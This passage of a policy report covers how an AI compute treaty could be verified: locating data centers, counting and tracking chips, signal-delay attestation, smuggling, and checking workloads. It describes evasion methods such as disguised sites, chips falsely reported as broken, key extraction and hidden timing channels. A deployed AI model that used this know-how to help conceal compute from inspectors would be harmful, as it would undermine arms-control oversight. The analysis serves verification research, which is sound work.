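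A site's chips are harder to estimate than its power. In November 2026 the group cut its estimate for another Huawei site, in Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after revising the mix of chips it thought was inside, while its power estimate fell by only 1%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Because they use different chips, Colossus 2 gets almost 1,200 H100-equivalents from each megawatt of IT power and Horinger fewer than 500, so an observer who knew only a site's power could misjudge its compute by a factor of 2.5.

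### What companies announce and what pictures show

FAS compared company statements with satellite images in two cases. Its analyst had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the comparison and the database are not fully independent.

The first case was a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the builder, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before showed a marked-out perimeter and disturbed soil. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. But an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not seem to be nearing completion until August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but its schedule also slipped, from a promised opening by the third quarter of 2025 to completion of the first phase in December 2026.

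The second case was the original Colossus site in Memphis. Local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image in October showed 12.

The turbine case resembles verifying a simple treaty limit. Observers counted the turbines, found too many, and later confirmed that the number had fallen. They could do this because turbines, unlike chips, stand outdoors. The Ajman case is less relevant to a covert project, because Khazna apparently exaggerated its progress, whereas a state hiding a data center would announce nothing for analysts to check.

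### Heat

Over 100 days, the 40 MW cluster in the running example releases as much energy as a nuclear explosion of about 80 kilotons. Because the cluster releases this energy gradually, it warms equipment rather than producing a signal that instruments can detect worldwide.

Thermal sensors measure the infrared radiation that surfaces emit because of their temperature. Unlike optical sensors, they work at night (NASA, 2026). They could help show both whether a data center exists and whether it is running.

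Most thermal satellites produce coarse images. The thermal sensor on the US Landsat satellites has a resolution of 100 meters, which processing can refine to 30. That was enough for the news outlet Amenaza Roboto to detect the heat of a 12 MW data center, in a story on the Pulitzer Center's website. HAQAST (2025), a NASA-backed research program, also found that a data center in Atlanta was warmer than its surroundings. Measuring a data center's power use from its heat is much harder than detecting the heat, because sunlight also warms roofs.

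*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) compared satellite temperature records from before and after thousands of data centers opened. The ground was about 2°C warmer on average once a site was operating, and 1°C warmer as far as 4.5 km away. If waste heat caused this warming, satellites could be used to detect when a data center had started operating.

But the buildings themselves are a more likely cause. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, points out that most of the sites used only about 10 to 20 MW and that operators switch them on gradually, which does not fit an abrupt rise. Judge argues that concrete roofs and parking lots could account for the whole increase, and the blogger Andy Masley makes a similar case. Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which advises the data center industry, but arithmetic supports the objection.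 A load of 15 MW spread over a circle with a radius of 4.5 km is about 0.24 watts per square meter, while sunlight averages around 200. The study probably detected construction, which optical satellites can date more easily.

Newer sensors are much sharper. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal imagery, released a 3.5-meter-resolution image showing which chillers and transformers at a Texas site were active. It launched another satellite with this resolution in March 2026. SatVu's *Hot or Not* compared images of a gas export plant from May and July and found that one processing unit had started up in between. The images also showed which of the plant's turbines were running.

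Thermal imaging can probably distinguish an active data center from an idle one. But SatVu did not estimate the Texas site's power or give an error rate, and FAS still lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research. The Texas site was also a bitcoin mine, where computers earn cryptocurrency, and its heat looks much like that of an AI data center.

### Electricity

The equipment that delivers electricity is easier to observe from abroad than the electricity itself. At the original Colossus site, the local utility had published a map showing a planned substation with a capacity of 150 MW. The FAS analyst saw another substation of about the same size and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which matched the utility's plans. Such inferences would be harder to make where substations are indoors, as they often are in China and the UAE.

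American utilities, grid operators and permit offices publish a lot about large customers, and foreign governments can read it. A state with a covert project would keep such records secret, and a rival would need an informant or an intercepted document to learn what they contain.

Some sites may not appear in a utility's records. The largest proposed AI campuses would generate their own power off the grid, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). They would still need fuel and on-site turbines or other generators, which satellites can often see.

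Even an observer who knew a site's exact capacity would not know how much electricity it uses, because data centers typically draw an average of 60 to 80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI.

Training also has a distinctive electrical pattern. The chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again, so the power draw of a large cluster can swing by tens of megawatts within seconds. Inference serves many separate requests, so its power use tends to change more gradually as demand rises and falls. A meter on the site's power line might therefore help distinguish training from inference.

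A foreign state would have no such meter, and the signal is too weak to find elsewhere on the grid. China's grid carries more than a million megawatts, so 40 MW is less than 0.004% of the total. Operators also have commercial reasons to smooth the swings, which can damage equipment and destabilize the local grid. Batteries can do this, and satellite images show a battery facility next to Colossus 2. Measurements inside the data center would be more informative but require the host's consent.

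### A 40 MW site and a 1,000 MW site

The table applies these methods to the running example and to a site about the size of today's largest. Both figures are for total power, including cooling.

| | 40 MW site | 1,000 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| H100s it could power | 29,000 | 710,000 |
| Time for a 10^26 FLOP run using the whole site | 100 days | 4 days |
| Chillers of the kind at Colossus 2 | About 20 | About 500 |
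| Building area, at Ajman's planned density | 4 hectares | 100 hectares |
| Landsat thermal pixels it would fill | 4 | 100 |
| Likely range if the estimate is within a factor of 1.4 | 29–56 MW | 710–1,400 MW |

A 1,000 MW site would be very hard to keep secret because it changes the landscape and needs hundreds of chillers and as much power as a city. Rivals would usually have plenty of warning, since FAS estimates that a project typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, though it can be much faster. xAI bought a warehouse for Colossus 2 in March 2025, and by late August the site had 119 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2*.

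Analysts can also measure a 40 MW site once they know where it is. The first building at Horinger had 42 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI could date its start to no later than June 2025. But work there had begun with an official ceremony, so analysts did not have to search all of China for the site.

A rival could know all about the 1,000 MW site and still miss the run. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP would take 4% of the site's power for 100 days, or all of it for four days. A power estimate that could be wrong by hundreds of megawatts cannot reveal an extra 40 MW of load. A four-day run could also begin and end between two clear satellite images.

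### Searching among ordinary industry

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because the group concentrates on the United States and on large, recent sites, and generally includes American ones only if they will reach about 100 MW. But it acknowledges that smaller data centers are harder to find and could add up to a lot of compute. A government would have more resources for the search, but news reports and permits would help it less in a secretive country. FAS doubts that analysts can reliably find even the largest data centers from images alone if they don't know where to look.

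Electricity use would do little to narrow the search. China produces about 44 million tonnes of aluminum a year, and each tonne takes about 13.5 megawatt-hours, so its smelters draw almost 70,000 MW on average. That is more than three times the total capacity of all 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database. A single large smelter can use as much power as Colossus 2, and many paper mills and chemical plants use about 40 MW.

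Optical images can rule out most of these factories, since a smelter doesn't look like a data center. They are less useful for ruling out bitcoin mines and data centers that do other kinds of computing. The amount of cooling helps somewhat, because AI chips produce a lot of heat in a small space. At Horinger, analysts left one of three zones out of their AI estimate because it lacked the cooling they expected.

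Undeclared AI data centers would be rare among such sites, so even a good filter would produce mostly false alarms, as in the earlier screening example. If 2,000 innocent sites each use about 40 MW, wrongly flagging only 2% of them creates 40 false alarms to investigate.

### Underground and disguised sites

Moving a data center underground would hide the building, but it would still need power and cooling. A cavity can muffle a nuclear explosion because it has to contain only a single burst of energy. But the 40 MW cluster produces heat for 100 days, and that heat has to escape through vents or into water. Excavation also takes time and leaves visible traces, such as roads and piles of rock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* emphasizes how hard it is to hide the chillers a large site needs.

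Disguise is a more serious problem at 40 MW than at 1,000 MW. Smaller data centers can occupy existing commercial or industrial buildings, which leaves little new construction for satellites to detect. Industrial sites may already have large power lines and cooling equipment, so analysts might see everything relevant and still mistake the data center for part of a factory.

There is little evidence of how often that would happen. Most owners of the sites in Epoch AI's database were not trying to hide them, and some publicized them, so the error ranges above may not apply to sites that are deliberately concealed. In a fairer test, analysts would look for data centers that another team had tried to disguise.

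### Whose work runs inside

Colossus 2 serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor. Outsiders learned about these customers from company announcements and news reports, since a new customer does not change the fans or the substation seen in imagery. Who owns the chips can also be unclear. In October 2026 Epoch AI changed the listed chip owner at a site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, from the data center company VNET to ByteDance, and marked the new entry as speculative.

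Satellite images also reveal little about whether a data center is used for training or inference. Both can use the same chips and cooling equipment, and a site can switch between them without any construction. Remote sensing is therefore more useful for checking compliance with a duty to declare large clusters than with the 10^26 FLOP rule. An intelligence service might establish that a rival has an undeclared 40 MW data center and roughly when it opened, but it would need other evidence to show that anyone had trained a model there.

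## Counting and tracking AI chips

A state that cannot find a rival's hidden data center might still notice that some of the rival's chips are unaccounted for. The running example, a 10^26 FLOP training run lasting 100 days, takes about 29,000 H100s wherever the developer puts them, and somebody had to make, sell and ship each one. Many researchers would therefore base verification on chips and supplement it with searches for data centers.

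### Why chips before buildings

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart make the fullest case for this order in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that AI could cause human extinction.

Scher and Thiergart's main worry is that small sites are hard to find. A data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 MW. They think a state could probably hide a 5,000-chip site. Six such sites would hold enough chips for the running example, if the developer could split the work between them.

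A search for data centers would also find many irrelevant buildings. In 2024 AI accounted for less than a fifth of the electricity that data centers used, so most of them had nothing to do with an AI agreement. AI's share of the industry has grown since then, which weakens this point a little. Some data centers run classified government networks that no state would want to open to inspectors. Inspectors who did get in would end up looking for AI chips, so Scher and Thiergart suggest starting with the chips.

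The most advanced chips also come from fewer than 20 factories, while there are tens of thousands of data centers.

Scher and Thiergart would still search for undeclared data centers, and they expect the search to work better if it only has to find sites with more than 50,000 chips. For smaller projects, an agreement would depend mostly on accurate chip accounting.

### From the lithography machine to the data center

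| Stage | What happens | Main companies |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei |
| Lithography equipment | Machines print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light | ASML |
| Fabrication | Factories build the processors on the wafers, layer by layer | TSMC, and SMIC for Huawei |
| Memory | Manufacturers stack memory chips into fast blocks | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
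| Packaging | Factories join the processor and its memory into one unit | TSMC, ASE, Amkor |
| Servers | Assemblers put the units into servers, often eight at a time | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro |

The AI chip supply chain is narrowest at its start, where one Dutch company, ASML, sells all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used to make advanced chips. The machines are the size of a bus and ASML ships a few dozen a year, so they are easy to track. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring such equipment would probably prevent covert production of advanced chips for years.

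Inspectors could also estimate the number of chips from memory makers' sales records. An H100 has five working stacks of memory, so a million H100s need five million stacks. If Nvidia reported fewer chips than the memory sales implied, inspectors would have reason to ask why.

Inspectors would do better to count finished chips after testing, and watch the factory destroy the rejects, than to count wafers. A wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100's, some of which turn out to be defective. If inspectors know that a factory processed 10,000 wafers, with room for 600,000 processors, but don't know whether 70% or 75% of the processors worked, their count is uncertain by 30,000 chips, enough for the running example.

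After packaging, the chips go to thousands of buyers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older method in which employees watched a production run and followed every sealed crate to its destination. The method was expensive and open to abuse, and AI chips now number in the millions.

Even the manufacturer may not know who will get a chip. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon from TSMC inside, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC had made it for another customer.

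### Keeping the accounts

Inventory accounting compares the number of chips a party should have with the number inspectors find. The first figure comes from a running balance:

expected stock = opening stock + production + transfers in − transfers out − losses

The opening stock is all the AI chips each party owns on the day the agreement starts. After that, factories report new chips, and a registry records who owns each chip and where it is. The seller and the buyer each report every transfer, so the two reports can be checked against each other.

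A state could report working chips as broken and keep them. If 3% of 20 million chips failed every year, 600,000 would drop out of the accounts, about 20 times as many as the running example needs. Inspectors would have to see the failed chips, or at least their serial numbers, before removing them from the accounts.

The physical count does not have to cover every chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit declared data centers and look for a random sample of the chips on the list. If a fraction d of the listed chips is missing and inspectors check n of them, the chance of noticing is about:

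1 − (1 − d)^n

If 1% of the chips are missing, checking a random sample of 300 gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 0.1% are missing, they need to check about 3,000, which is manageable for a team with scanners. The owner could still show the same chips at two sites on different days, so inspectors would also need cameras and seals, or visits to several sites at once.

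Small percentage errors matter because the stock of chips is so large. Suppose a country declares the equivalent of 20 million H100s and the accounts are accurate to within 1%. They could miss up to 200,000 chips, about seven times the 29,000 needed for the running example and enough to finish the run in about two weeks. Keeping the error below 29,000 chips would require accounts accurate to within 0.15%. The year-long version of the run takes only 7,900 H100s, so the accounts would have to be accurate to within 0.04%. If the stock doubles, the same percentage error covers twice as many chips.

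The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the same problem with nuclear material. Its inspectors use almost the same equation, and they call the difference between the recorded and physical inventories "material unaccounted for". A large plant may extract 8 tonnes of plutonium from spent fuel each year. An error of 1% is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The agency therefore also relies on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

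Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate items with serial numbers, while much of a plant's plutonium is in solutions and powders that operators can only measure approximately. An honest chip count could be almost exact. But missing plutonium can be easier to find because it emits radiation. Scher and Thiergart point out that an AI chip looks like any other computer part from a distance, so inspectors who discovered that chips were missing might never find them.

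### Chips already sold and chips made in China

The number of AI chips that already exist when tracking begins is the least reliable figure in the count, because companies sold millions of them before anyone proposed a registry. Scher and Thiergart think governments could locate "a significant fraction" of these chips with the help of national laws and the few companies that make the chips. That is plausible, but a significant fraction is far less than 99.85%.

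Old chips matter less to an agreement about the most advanced models as newer chips overtake them. They matter just as much under a fixed compute threshold, because an H100 that disappeared in 2024 can contribute as much to a 10^26 FLOP training run today as it could then.

A count of EUV machines would miss Huawei's processors, which SMIC makes in China with older lithography machines. The locations of SMIC's factories are well known, but foreign inspectors would need Beijing's consent to count their output. The quantities are large enough to matter. Epoch AI puts a single Huawei site, at Wuhu, at an estimated 53,000 H100 equivalents, almost twice the running example.

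US export controls can both help and hinder verification. Scher and Thiergart argue that controls make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to agree. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) rejects the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint, partly because the grey market is growing faster than the agencies that police it. Selling more chips might not restore the chokepoint either. Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that Washington's decision to sell Nvidia's H200 to China did not appear to be changing China's drive to build its own AI hardware and software. An agreement that counted only American-designed chips would therefore cover a shrinking part of China's compute.

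### Measuring distance by signal delay

Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Engineers call a chip's signed statement about itself an attestation.

The time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

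maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond. A round trip of 10 milliseconds means 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is usually closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. A cautious inspector would allow for radio links, which are about 50% faster, and use a limit of 1,500 km.

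A chip's owner can make it seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply. Making it seem closer is much harder, because the chip cannot sign the random number before receiving it. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers signal delay harder to falsify than GPS. Signal delay is less precise than GPS but still precise enough to enforce export controls. Southern China is about 2,000 km from Singapore, for example, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out a chip in mainland China. An equally fast reply to a server in Hong Kong would not, because Shenzhen is just across the border.

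Network delay is a poor way to tell which building a chip is in. A distance of 1 km adds only 10 microseconds to a signal's round trip, and ordinary network delays vary by more than that. A treaty that required chips to stay in declared data centers would need either a server inside each data center or inspectors.

### What a signed reply proves

A valid reply shows that a device with a registered chip's key was within a certain distance of the server at a certain moment. It does not show what the chip was computing or for whom. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving a US company or an intermediary with ties to China.

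A chip's failure to reply proves little, because the chip may be switched off, broken or in another country. If 0.5% of 20 million chips were offline for innocent reasons, inspectors would have 100,000 cases to sort through. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares several ways of locating chips and concludes that the most robust is measuring signal delay, backed by physical inspections to follow up leads. It also warns that this method has significant shortcomings that policymakers have largely overlooked.

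The best-known shortcoming is key extraction, in which someone copies the secret key out of a chip and puts it in another device. That device could then answer from the approved location while the chip was used elsewhere. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would be safe from the most capable governments, which could spend billions of dollars and take chips apart in their own laboratories.

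One proposal is to add a secure processor next to an AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Engineers might need one to two years to develop this system and another year to produce and fit it. It could be added to existing chips, but only those that inspectors had already found.

### The cryptography announcement of December 5

Location checks also depend on the mathematics behind digital signatures. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

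Encryption flaws found by AI models may or may not put chip signatures at risk. The H100's key relies on elliptic curves, the mathematics that also protects Bitcoin transactions, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies left open whether the flaws affect elliptic curves.

Each chip's secret key has a matching public key, which the registry would hold so that inspectors could check signatures. An attacker who could calculate secret keys from public ones could imitate any chip in the registry without touching it. This could be worse than key extraction, which takes physical access and works on one chip at a time.

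New chips could use post-quantum signatures. Chips already sold are harder to upgrade, because manufacturers often build the original key into the hardware, where a software update cannot securely replace it. Some of these chips might need an additional processor like the one Scher and Thiergart propose. They warned in 2024 that more capable AI might undermine cryptographic methods trusted at the time.

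The weaknesses also create a diplomatic problem, because two American companies and the US government know what they are and China presumably does not. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to reject any signature they suspected the US government could forge. This problem would not affect physical counts.

### Nvidia's tracking tool

Companies already use some of these techniques. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google tracks the AI chips in its own data centers for security reasons. Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across several sites, but Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

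*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced it would require neoclouds outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the tool locates chips by combining data from the servers with signal delays, and covers more than 100,000 chips.

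This trial is useful but small, since 100,000 chips would be 0.5% of a stock of 20 million. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Nvidia did not give a start date or say whether the requirement covers equipment already installed. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers to check that the chips are where they should be.

### What is known about smuggling

CSET's researchers call it "indisputable" that smuggled chips are reaching China and other unauthorized countries, but they consider the exact volume unknown. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The low end is about a third of what the running example needs, and the middle estimate is almost five times what it needs.

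AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites two large cases: a Shenzhen vendor who arranged a delivery worth more than $100 million, and an Indian pharmaceutical company through which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia in six months. If the chips sent to Russia were all H100s, they would be enough for the year-long version of the run.

Authorities have caught some smugglers. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 4,300 chips at the price per chip in the Russian case. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that in November 2026 federal investigators were looking into whether other chips had been illegally rerouted, and that the Commerce Department had restricted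 seven Asian firms.

These cases came from ordinary police work, not attestations. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered high-risk, as Reuters reported and Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the export controls, but it has so few resources that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a real crackdown as almost impossible.

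The record on chip smuggling suggests it would be hard to count the AI chips that countries already hold when a treaty begins. Smugglers are private businesses that have to find buyers and make a profit, yet the high end of the best public estimate of how many chips they moved in one year is more than ten times the low end. A government hiding its own chips would not need buyers or profits, so its stock could be even harder to estimate.

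### US law in December 2026

Chinese companies can also get around export controls by renting chips abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Enforcing the rule requires knowing who the data centers' customers are, because location checks would show only that the chips are where they are supposed to be. Nvidia told its partners that it would apply the rule worldwide.

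Congress has been working on location checks since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Within a year of becoming law, the bill would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them.

The Chip Security Act allows for checks other than attestation. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" audits at the buyer's site and skip signal-delay checks. Rehman, who has no legal training, also makes the good objection that the bill does not require surprise visits, so an owner could bring chips back before the auditors arrived.

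The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called location checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing or comment on Foster's account. Nvidia's own requirement for neoclouds has since made the association's position harder to defend.

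In November, lawmakers were considering the act and two other chip bills for the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to attach three such bills. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips, including the B200, to China for at least 18 months. None of these bills was law as of December 5.

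### Tracking for one government and tracking for two

An export-control system helps one government keep its chips away from another, whereas a treaty would require each government to show the other what chips it has. Both would use much of the same technology, but for several reasons an export-control system cannot simply be converted into a system for verifying a treaty.

The Chip Security Act applies only to chips that leave the United States. A treaty registry would also have to include the millions of chips inside the country, which China would certainly want to know about, and the chips that Huawei designs.

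Export enforcement and treaty verification also face different opponents. CSET's researchers expect location checks to help by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs, and a system can do both while missing many chips. Under a treaty, the suspected violator would be a state with its own chip engineers and years to find ways around the checks.

CSET recommends that a third party certified by the US Bureau of Industry and Security run the tracking system's servers. This makes sense for export controls, but Beijing would be unlikely to accept such an operator as neutral. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied building any. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether embedded tracking would also damage other customers' trust in American technology.

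A neutral operator would not be enough to establish mutual trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the most serious security challenges for checks built into chips, because whoever designs or makes a chip could leave a hidden way to falsify its replies. The two governments would have to examine each other's designs and test finished chips against them. No rival states have yet done this for AI chips.

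Export controls give China a reason to underreport its chips even if it intends to keep the agreement. An honest declaration of its opening stock would include smuggled chips, whose serial numbers could lead US prosecutors to the people who supplied them. If China left those chips out and inspectors found them later, the chips would look like a covert stockpile. Negotiators might have to promise that neither side would use the declarations for prosecutions, but it would be hard to win support for that promise in Washington.

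Physical counting avoids most of the technical difficulties, since inspectors from each side can read a serial number without trusting the other's cryptography. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work suggests that visits like those under the START nuclear treaties could begin almost immediately with existing technology. The two governments would first have to let each other's inspectors into their data centers.

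## Checking what declared data centers are running

Suppose two rival states have counted their chips and opened their data centers to each other's inspectors. One declared site has 100,000 H100s, and its operator says all of them run finished models for customers. The 100-day training run used as an example throughout this report would need 29,000 of those chips. If the operator started such a run without declaring it, an inspector walking through the building would see no difference.

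Inspectors therefore need evidence of what the chips compute. The operator will not simply hand it over, because it includes customers' conversations, the developer's code and the models. Most proposals leave the evidence on site and give inspectors a way to check it there.

### Records that the operator cannot rewrite

The operator could log the chips, program and input data used for every job. To stop the operator from rewriting the log before an inspection, inspectors can require cryptographic commitments. The operator puts each record through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, and sends the string to the inspectors as the work happens. Changing one character of the record produces a different string, and nobody can practically recover the record from the string. When the inspectors later ask about a job, the operator has to produce a record that gives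 the same string.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes a design for two hostile states in which the full records never leave the data center and inspectors hold only hashes of them. Inspectors can recheck old records with better software, so a cheater would have to fool future methods as well as present ones.

A commitment shows that a record has not changed, but not that it was true or that the log is complete. The operator could commit to a false entry from the start or leave a job out.

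The evidence could instead come from the chips. Some processors have a protected area that runs a program and signs a statement identifying it, a form of attestation. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates this as a near-term option for inference because suitable hardware is already on sale, though Anthropic and OpenAI do not document such a feature in their services. Training is harder to check this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that detailed workload checks of this kind are "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data". Key extraction would also threaten these signatures, as it does location checks.

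### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable, so inspectors do not have to rely on the operator to record it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a gateway that handles all data entering or leaving a group of AI chips. The gateway hashes the traffic and sends the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator stores the traffic itself.

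The operator has to be sure that the inspectors' device does not leak secrets, so a glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends out. The operator can then recalculate the hashes to confirm that the device sent nothing else. Neither state has to trust a chip that the other made. The gateway also has to block messages hidden in the timing of the data or in unused parts of the data packets, so it changes the timing and fills the unused parts with random numbers that both sides help to generate.

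This gateway is meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving unnoticed, since a finished model would appear as a large outgoing file that no declared job explains. If the operator used the secret model inside the building instead, its answers would still have to pass through the gateway. Guards and sensors would have to prevent anyone from carrying out a storage drive or installing a hidden radio link. The gateway would not reveal the training run directly. Taps on the cables between chips could capture the training traffic, but Cankaya notes that those cables carry far more data and are harder to tap.

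### Recomputing a sample

Once the inspectors have committed records, they can repeat some of the work on separate hardware and compare the results. They do not have to repeat all of it. The formula is the same as for missing chips. If a fraction f of the work is illicit and inspectors check n random pieces, the chance of finding at least one illicit piece is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

So 300 checks again give a 95% chance when f is 1%. When f is 0.1%, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance. The formula does not depend on the total amount of work, so a large site needs no more checks than a small one with the same fraction of illicit work.

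The secret run would take 29% of the compute at the 100,000-chip site, and ten checks would have a 97% chance of finding part of it. At a 1,000 MW site with 710,000 H100s, it would take 4%, and inspectors would need 74 checks for a 95% chance. These figures assume that every piece of work the inspectors choose from used the same amount of compute. If the operator logged the whole run as one job among a million customer requests, a random choice of jobs would almost certainly miss it. Inspectors should therefore make each job's chance of being checked proportional to the compute it used.

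The formula also assumes that checking an illicit piece of work always exposes it. If a check exposes it only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance, rather than 95%, of finding illicit work that makes up 1% of the total.

Sampling works only if the records are complete. If the operator leaves an illicit training run out of them, no number of checks on the recorded work will find it. So inspectors also have to compare the recorded work with what the chips could have done. If the records account for only 60,000 of a data center's 100,000 chips, the operator has to show that the others were idle.

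The results also have to be reproducible, which AI calculations often are not. Chips round their results after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Even a tiny difference can change the next word a model produces. Software can prevent this by fixing the order. Cankaya points to Verde, a system that produces identical results on several kinds of Nvidia chips. The AI company Thinking Machines reports a slowdown of about 5% from such software.

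Even rare technical faults would cause false alarms. If one in 1,000 results from honest operators failed to match, 3,200 checks would produce about three mismatches. In Cankaya's design, an operator fails the check if it cannot produce a record that matches the hash. A result that comes out differently only starts an investigation, because a fault may have caused it. The two states would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate, or a cheater could blame every mismatch on faulty equipment.

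The inspecting state and the host state would each run the check on their own computers, in a sealed room at the data center. A verdict would leave the room only if both sets of computers produced it. This protects the operator's secrets, but it requires a second, smaller computing facility that inspectors and hosts can both guard.

### Slower links and memory wipes

Inspectors could make training impractical instead of proving that nobody is doing it. Training requires groups of chips to exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model, while inference often requires each group to do little more than receive questions and send answers. Limiting the links between groups would therefore slow training much more than inference.

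If each rack of chips could send only 10 megabytes a second, sending a model with a trillion one-byte parameters once would take about 28 hours. In ordinary training, the racks exchange a similar amount of data every few seconds.

Developers can train with less communication. Covenant-72B, a much smaller model, was trained by exchanging updates only every 30 steps and compressing them 146-fold. If the same method worked for a model with a trillion settings, each update would be about 27 gigabytes and take 46 minutes to send. Assuming ten seconds per step, the chips would calculate for five minutes and then wait for the update to be sent. This would make training about ten times slower, so the 100-day run would take almost three years. However, only 20 groups of chips trained Covenant-72B, and it is uncertain how well the method would work with thousands.

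Memory checks would make such training harder still. Inspectors could fill a rack's memory with random data and then ask for all of it back. A correct reply would mean the memory had no room for anything else, so a partly trained model could not have survived. The operator would then reload an approved model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that wipes every few minutes would erase new versions of a model before anyone could copy them out.

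Wipes are still far too slow for this. In a first test by the engineering company Amodo Design, wiping a rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Moving the storage drives out of the rack might cut the time to about 43 minutes. A link limited to 10 megabytes a second could carry about 860 gigabytes out of a rack in 24 hours, almost all of a trillion-parameter model, but only 26 gigabytes in 43 minutes.

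### Recognizing training by its electric current

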